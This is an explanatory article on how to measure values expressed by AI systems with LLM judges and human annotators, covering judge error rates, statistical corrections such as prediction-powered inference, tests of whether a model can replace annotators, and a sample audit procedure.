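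*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) labeled the answer options before testing the models. It used 3,302 moral dilemmas written by GPT-4o, each with five increasingly serious steps and two possible actions at every step. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus each assigned every action one of six moral foundations (including liberty) and one of Schwartz's ten values, and the study kept the majority label. Nine models then chose between the actions. Most favored care throughout, but their preference for fairness grew as the dilemmas escalated.

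This method scores every model with the same labels, so a model can't look more caring just because its writing style misleads the judge. However, errors in the labels can still affect the conclusions. GPT-4o-mini labeled 35% of the actions as care, while DeepSeek-V3 labeled 42%. In a detailed example from Wu and colleagues, the final label for one action is liberty, although two of the three models chose care.

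*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* mostly avoids the labeling problem by asking models to rate how wrong 116 short scenarios are. Psychologists had written each scenario to violate one moral foundation or just a social norm, so nobody had to label the models' answers. OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially leniently. This method measures how models rate disloyalty when asked, which may differ from how often loyalty appears in their ordinary answers.

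### Why approving a label is a weaker test than choosing one

Twelve graduate students checked Wu and colleagues' labels on 120 dilemmas, three students per dilemma. They saw the label for an action and answered yes or no, accepting 80.3% of the moral foundation labels and 83.5% of the Schwartz labels. The table compares this check with the others.

| Study | Annotator | What people did | Result |
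|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Approved or rejected lists of values | 98.8% accepted |
| Wu and colleagues | Three language models | Approved or rejected single labels | 80.3% and 83.5% accepted |
| Obi and colleagues | RoBERTa | Judged whether labels were correct | 84% correct |
| Obi and colleagues | Five researchers | Labeled the same texts separately | Alpha .85 |
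| Rakshit and colleagues | Two GPT-4.1 models | Chose their own labels first | Kappa about .62 |

The judge with a kappa of .62 faced one of the hardest tests, so its score doesn't necessarily make it the worst annotator. People who label blind have to decide which values apply without seeing anyone else's answer, which is harder than deciding whether a given label is acceptable, since several may be. For example, a reader could accept justice, compassion and autonomy as labels for the argument against three-strikes laws. If three models each chose a different one, they would all score 100% despite disagreeing completely.

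The wording of the question can make this worse. Wu and colleagues mentioned the most appropriate value in their instructions, but on the answer buttons they asked only whether the action "aligns with" the value shown. Giving a sandwich to a hungry stranger aligns with benevolence, although universalism fits better.

Seeing a label can also change how people read a passage. Someone who wouldn't have thought of purity may find signs of it after seeing it as a label. Huang and colleagues' reviewers saw both the labels and the model's reasoning for them before judging the labels.

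An approval rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people approve of wrong labels. Suppose the students accepted the best label for an action 90% of the time. If they accepted a second-best label 50% of the time, an approval rate of 80.3% would mean that the models had chosen the best label for about 76% of actions:

(.803 − .50) / (.90 − .50) ≈ .76

If the students accepted second-best labels 70% of the time, the same calculation would give only 52%. Neither the students' task nor Huang and colleagues' check included deliberately wrong labels, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

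Lenient scoring can raise a model's measured accuracy without any change in its labels. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study of Russian texts, accepting any of a model's top three choices, instead of only the first, raised the share of answers counted as correct by about 21 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues had a good reason to ask reviewers whether they approved of the labels. With thousands of possible labels, two people working independently would rarely choose the same words, even if they read a conversation the same way. But approval shows only that the lists seemed reasonable to reviewers, not that another annotator would have produced similar percentages.

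### When the judge makes more errors on one system

A judge's kappa, even when correct, can hide the errors that matter most in a comparison. Suppose two AI systems each express compassion in 5% of their answers, and the judge catches 80% of those answers. It also wrongly flags 2% of system A's other answers but 5% of system B's, perhaps because B uses warmer language.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
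| Answers that express compassion | 5% | 5% |
| Correctly flagged | 4% | 4% |
| Wrongly flagged | 1.9% | 4.75% |
| Measured rate | 5.9% | 8.75% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 68% | 46% |

Systems A and B express compassion equally often, but B's measured rate is almost one and a half times A's. The measured order can even be wrong. If B expressed compassion in only 4% of its answers, its measured rate would be 8.0%, still well above A's.

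Over both systems, this judge would label 96% of answers correctly and have a kappa of .63, almost the same as Rakshit and colleagues' judge. Their kappa covers more kinds of label, so the two kappas aren't strictly comparable, but a kappa at this level doesn't rule out a large false difference between systems. A significance test wouldn't help either, because with 1,000 answers from each system the false difference would be significant at about p = .01, and more answers would only make it look more certain.

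A small check would probably miss the problem. If people checked 40 answers from each system, they could expect to find about one wrong flag for A and two for B.

The size of the false difference depends on how common the value is. If p is the true rate, s is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

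For a rare value, 1 − p is close to 1, so any difference in f between two systems adds almost its full size to the measured gap. For a common value, differences in s matter more. If two systems have the same s and f, the judge ranks them correctly as long as s is larger than f, but it understates the gap. With the judge's error rates for system A, true rates of 5% and 10% would appear as 5.9% and 9.8%.

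### Which claims can tolerate errors?

The same formula shows which conclusions a judge's labels can support if the judge catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 68% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 98% |

The claim **that a value appears at all** tolerates the most error, because people can read the flagged passages and one clear case is enough. Huang and colleagues found labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly in around 0.01% of conversations, or about 30 conversations per label. A very low rate of wrong flags could produce that many, so the percentages mean little. But the labels led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), which they passed to safety teams to investigate.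 Showing that a value never appears is much harder. If a system expresses a value in 0.1% of its answers, this judge has a 45% chance of finding no true case in a sample of 1,000 answers.

When measuring a **change over time** in one system, most of the labeling errors should stay the same and largely cancel out if the judge, the prompt and the kinds of conversation stay the same. But even a small change in the judge can distort the comparison. If an update raised its rate of wrong flags from 2% to 3%, a value with a true rate of 5% would seem to become 16% more common. Changes in what users ask about can also affect the results. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice, so that value would become more common if more people asked for such advice, even if Claude's behavior stayed the same. A new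 version of the model being measured may also write differently, in which case the comparison is between two systems.

**A ranking of systems** is riskier because error rates are more likely to differ between systems. It is safest when the gaps are large and every system answers the same questions. Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B differed by only .0002 in how well their direct advice matched their stated values, so their order means nothing. Rankings based on real use can also reflect what people use each system for. In Huang and colleagues' samples, 62% of the conversations with Claude 3 Opus were subjective, compared with 43% of those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People were evidently using the two models for different things, which could make the models' values look different even if the labels were perfect.

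Labels must be more accurate to give a precise overall rate than to rank systems, because errors could cancel out when two systems are compared. The table shows that rare values look too common and common ones too rare. A rough claim is much safer. A measured rate of 41% is good evidence that the value is common, but it would be wrong to report that 41% of answers express it.

**A verdict on one passage** leaves the least room for error. When a value is present in 1% of passages, fewer than a third of this judge's flags are correct. The judge may also give a different answer when run again, especially on subjective questions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each predicted the emoji for every tweet five times, with settings meant to keep the answers stable, but the answers varied for more than half of the tweets. Before a company removes a training example or rejects an answer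 because a judge found the wrong value in it, someone should read the text, preferably without seeing the judge's label.

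## How can value labels be made more trustworthy?

Researchers can ask annotators clearer questions, use more annotators, or correct a model's totals using a human-labeled sample. Correction has the best evidence behind it, but it only moves the totals toward what the human annotators would have said. If the annotators misunderstand a value such as compassion, the corrected totals will contain the same mistake.

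### Clearer questions

Several changes to a labeling task can reduce confusion about what "expresses" means and which value fits a passage.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask separately about mention and endorsement | Annotators interpret "expresses" differently | Twice as many judgments |
| Offer a "none" option | Annotators invent values for neutral text | Annotators may use it to avoid hard cases |
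| Label sentences or highlighted spans | Long documents contain many values | Annotators lose context |
| Give examples at the borders between values | Annotators confuse similar values | Researchers have to draw some arbitrary lines |

*Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (GESIS Methods Hub, 2026), a tutorial on labeling Schwartz values, recommends splitting documents into sentences, labeling each sentence, and combining the results. Splitting loses context, but one classifier in the tutorial, the winner of the 2024 Touché competition, recovers some of it by also using earlier sentences and the labels it gave them.

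That classifier also scores whether a value is attained or constrained, but these scores can't replace a label for endorsement. A report that a flood left people homeless describes security as constrained, but the writer may care a great deal about security.

Examples are most useful where annotators are likely to disagree. For instance, the instructions could say that helping a sick friend is benevolence and helping strangers abroad is universalism. Islam and Goldwasser gave annotators eight explained examples covering six moral foundations and text with no moral content, followed by two practice items. They report that labels and explanations from a language model made the task easier and the results more accurate. But the annotators saw the model's label before giving their own, so their agreement with it was not independent.

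The evidence that changing the task design helps is mostly indirect, because studies with different questions usually also have different texts and annotators. A team can test new instructions cheaply by having its annotators label the same 100 passages, with a randomly chosen half using the old instructions and the other half using the new ones.

### More annotators

Averaging several annotators' labels reduces random error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of k annotators, where r is the reliability of one:

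R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is .2, six annotators give (6 × .2) / (1 + 5 × .2) = 1.2 / 2, or .6.

| Annotators | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 3 | .43 |
| 6 | .60 |
| 16 | .80 |
| 36 | .90 |

Clearer questions can greatly reduce the number of annotators needed. If they raised the reliability of one annotator from .2 to .5, four annotators would be enough to reach .8.

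More annotators help only if there is a shared answer for the average to approach. Suppose 70% of people who distrust the police see fairness in a tweet about the arrest of six officers, but only 10% of people who support the police do. In a panel with equal numbers of both, about 40% will mark fairness, so the majority label is "no". If 80% of the panel distrust the police, about 58% will mark it and the label becomes "yes". Adding annotators makes each panel's percentage more precise but doesn't show which panel is right. In such cases researchers should report the split, or use personalized labels if they need to know which values a particular reader would see.

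Researchers who only want to know how common a value is should usually spend their budget on more passages rather than more labels per passage. If the correlation between two labels of the same passage (r) is .2, labeling 1,000 passages once gives an average with half the variance of labeling 167 passages six times. They still need several labels on some passages to measure agreement.

### Correcting a model's totals

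Suppose a model labels 10,000 passages and marks 30% as compassionate. People then label a random sample of 200 without seeing the model's answers.

| | Model marks compassion | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People mark compassion | 24 | 6 |
| People don't | 36 | 134 |

People marked 15% of the sample, half the model's rate. Three methods use this sample to correct the model's total.

**Misclassification correction** rearranges the formula for a judge's measured rate, m, to find the true rate, p:

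p = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the sample, the model correctly marks 24 of the 30 real cases (s = .80) and wrongly marks 36 of the 170 other passages (f = .212). The corrected rate is (.30 − .212) / (.80 − .212), or 15%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that adds the average difference between human and model labels to the model's overall rate. That gives 30% + (15% − 30%), again 15%.

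**Design-based supervised learning** comes from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It first learns to predict the human label from the model's label and any other useful information. In this example, people confirm 40% of the model's yeses and mark 4.3% of its noes, so those become the predictions. Each passage then gets a corrected score:

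corrected score = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labeled the passage and 0 otherwise, and π is the passage's chance of being in the human sample. If that chance is 2%, each gap between a human label and a prediction is multiplied by 50, so that the labeled passages also represent the unlabeled ones. The corrected scores also average 15%.

The model's rate was the same in the sample as in the whole collection, so all three methods give the same answer as the human labels alone, but they differ in precision.

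| Method | Estimate | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 30% | 0.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 15% | 2.5 points |
| Misclassification correction | 15% | 5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original form | 15% | 3.1 points |
| Design-based supervised learning | 15% | 2.2 points |

The original form of prediction-powered inference is less precise here than using the human labels alone, because the model makes so many mistakes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving inaccurate predictions less weight, which would bring the standard error down to about 2.2 points too. Even then, the 10,000 model labels would add only about as much information as 50 more human labels, though labels from a more accurate model would add more.

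Egami and colleagues found similarly modest gains on real data. They estimated how often categories occurred in 17 datasets, using labels from Flan-UL2, an older language model, and 100 human labels per dataset. For misinformation, the model's uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. The correction raised that to 96%. The corrected estimate's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. For hate speech, these errors were 3.6 and 3.7 points.

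Design-based supervised learning also works for comparisons, such as whether one party appeals to loyalty more than another. It requires only that every passage have a known, nonzero chance of being chosen for human labeling. Researchers can therefore sample more of the passages that a model flags for a rare value, as long as they also sample some that it doesn't flag.

Misclassification correction is the only one of the three that can use error rates from an earlier study, but this is risky because the rates may differ in new texts. According to Skorski and Landowska, Claude Sonnet 4 missed care in 7.2% of the tweets that expressed it and wrongly marked 35.8% of the others as expressing it. If it marked 45% of a new collection of tweets as expressing care, correcting with these error rates would give 16%. But the true rate would be 24% if it wrongly marked 30% of the other tweets there,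 and 9% if it wrongly marked 40%.

### When the human sample is unreliable

Random human errors that cancel out only make a corrected estimate less precise, but errors that don't cancel out bias it. Suppose the people in the compassion example recognize half of the compassionate passages and wrongly mark 7% of the others, close to the average human error rates that Skorski and Landowska estimated for care in tweets. The human rate of 15% would then mean a true rate of (.15 − .07) / (.50 − .07), or about 19%.

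Adding more labels of equally poor quality can make the estimate more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong rate. With 200 human labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 19% and barely includes the true rate. With 2,000, it would run from about 13.6% to 16.4% and exclude the true rate. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels.

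Researchers can avoid part of this problem by estimating how often readers of a certain kind see compassion. They then need random samples of both those readers and the passages, and they shouldn't describe the result as the amount of compassion "in" the text.

### Can a model replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model represents a group of annotators about as well as the group's own members do.

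1. At least three people and the model label the same passages, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each passage, they compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
3. They calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. They test whether the model's figure is higher than the person's figure minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of .2 for experts, .15 for trained annotators and .1 for crowd workers.
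5. They repeat this for every person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the person does better on 15 of 100 passages, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 73. The model does at least as well as the person on 85% of passages, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%. The model doesn't beat this person with an allowance of .1 (p = .09), but it does with an allowance of .2 (p < .001). Because the allowance can change the outcome, researchers should choose and justify it before they see the results.

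When a value is rare, a model that labels every passage "no" will tie with people on most of them. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the passages so that each label counts equally. If the other annotators see compassion in 5 of 100 passages, each of those five then counts 19 times as much as each of the other 95. The result will depend heavily on those few passages unless the researchers collect more that show compassion.

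The test also requires the same annotators to label all the passages, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing three human labels per passage and replacing one with the model's. The model passes if the results show with enough confidence that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by no more than 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of .40, it may fall no lower than .34. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings. Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 47%, which is probably somewhat inflated because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

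Passing the test means little if people hardly agree. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least .2, because in their simulations a model that labeled at random began to pass when agreement fell below .1. In the Twitter corpus of moral foundations, 26 of the 70 kappas for single labels and topics are below .2. In those cases, researchers should improve the human labels before testing whether a model can replace them.

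A model can also pass the test by following the majority while misrepresenting a smaller group, so Omar and colleagues suggest running it separately within each relevant group.

### How annotation choices change conclusions

A model that passes can still lead to a wrong conclusion if its error rates differ between the groups or systems being compared. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often model labels change a study's result. It defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not, because of choices such as the model or prompt.

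In one study, researchers used 18 language models from 2024 and 2025 on 37 labeling tasks, including political ideology and hate speech. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, by running the same analysis on human labels and on model labels. They counted the model-label result as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in statistical significance or direction. The error rate, averaged equally over cases with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. With GPT-4o's labels, the analysis showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none.

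Results were easy to manipulate deliberately through the choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction.

None of the 37 tasks involved moral foundations or Schwartz values, so the exact rates may not apply to value labels. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which would exclude many of the hardest passages in a value dataset. However, the human results were also estimates, and two analyses can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even when their results barely differ. Errors were most common near that threshold.

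High human agreement didn't predict a lower risk of wrong conclusions, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee sound ones. Corrections, including design-based supervised learning, greatly reduced false positives but missed many more real differences. In these tests, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used model labels. An inaccurate model adds little information, which makes this result less surprising.

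Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and analysis in advance and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't out yet, so researchers can't try prompts on it first. This prevented at least 60% of the manipulated results in the settings tested, but researchers have to wait for the model to be released.

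### What to report

Researchers should report agreement separately for each value, along with how often that value was labeled, because an average can hide the fact that people barely agree on a label like purity. They should also publish each annotator's labels, or at least how many annotators gave each passage a label, so that readers can apply a different voting rule.

Comparing results from several defensible tools or prompts shows how much they depend on the choice of tool. In one comparison, that choice was enough to reverse findings about party manifestos. The GESIS Methods Hub's tutorial makes such comparisons fairly easy by running different classifiers on the same text. Its dictionary labels the sentence "affirmative action helps with employment equity" as self-direction and achievement but not as universalism, the value that includes equality, and an auditor who used only the dictionary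 might never notice the omission.

### A minimum procedure for an audit

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its AI assistant shows more compassion to people in debt than the old version does.

1. **Define the claim.** The company decides to measure how often a reader sees the assistant endorse compassion. It gives both versions the same 5,000 questions and registers its analysis in advance.
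2. **Test the instructions.** Six people who don't work on the assistant label 50 practice replies. The instructions include a "no compassion" option and borderline examples, such as a reply that says "sorry to hear that" and then only lists repayment rules. The company revises anything unclear and discards these labels.
3. **Label a random sample.** The six people label 900 replies from each version, one person per reply, without knowing the version or any model's label. Each person labels equal numbers from both versions, so that personal habits affect them about equally. Two more of the six also label 100 of the replies from each version, to measure agreement.
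4. **Label everything with two LLM judges.** Both judges get the same definition as the people.
5. **Correct each version separately.** One judge may make more mistakes on the new version's writing style.
6. **Report all the results.** These include agreement, base rates, and each judge's figures before and after correction.

This takes 2,200 human judgments, or about 37 hours at one minute each. The first judge's results might look like this:

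| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the judge marks | 22% | 31% |
| Judge's yeses that people confirm | 41% | 35% |
| Judge's noes that people mark | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Corrected rate | 14% | 16% |

Correcting the first judge's results with human labels shrinks its gap from 9 points to 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5. The company can reject the 9-point gap but can't tell which version readers find more compassionate. The second judge marks 18% of the old version's replies as compassionate and 17% of the new version's, so it scores the old version higher. After correction, its gap is also about 2 points in favor of the new version, because both corrected results depend mostly on the same human labels.

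If alpha among the three people who labeled the same replies is .35, the company shouldn't judge any one reply by a single label. To find out whether a 2-point gap is real, it would need about four times as many human labels in the main sample, which would take around 120 hours.
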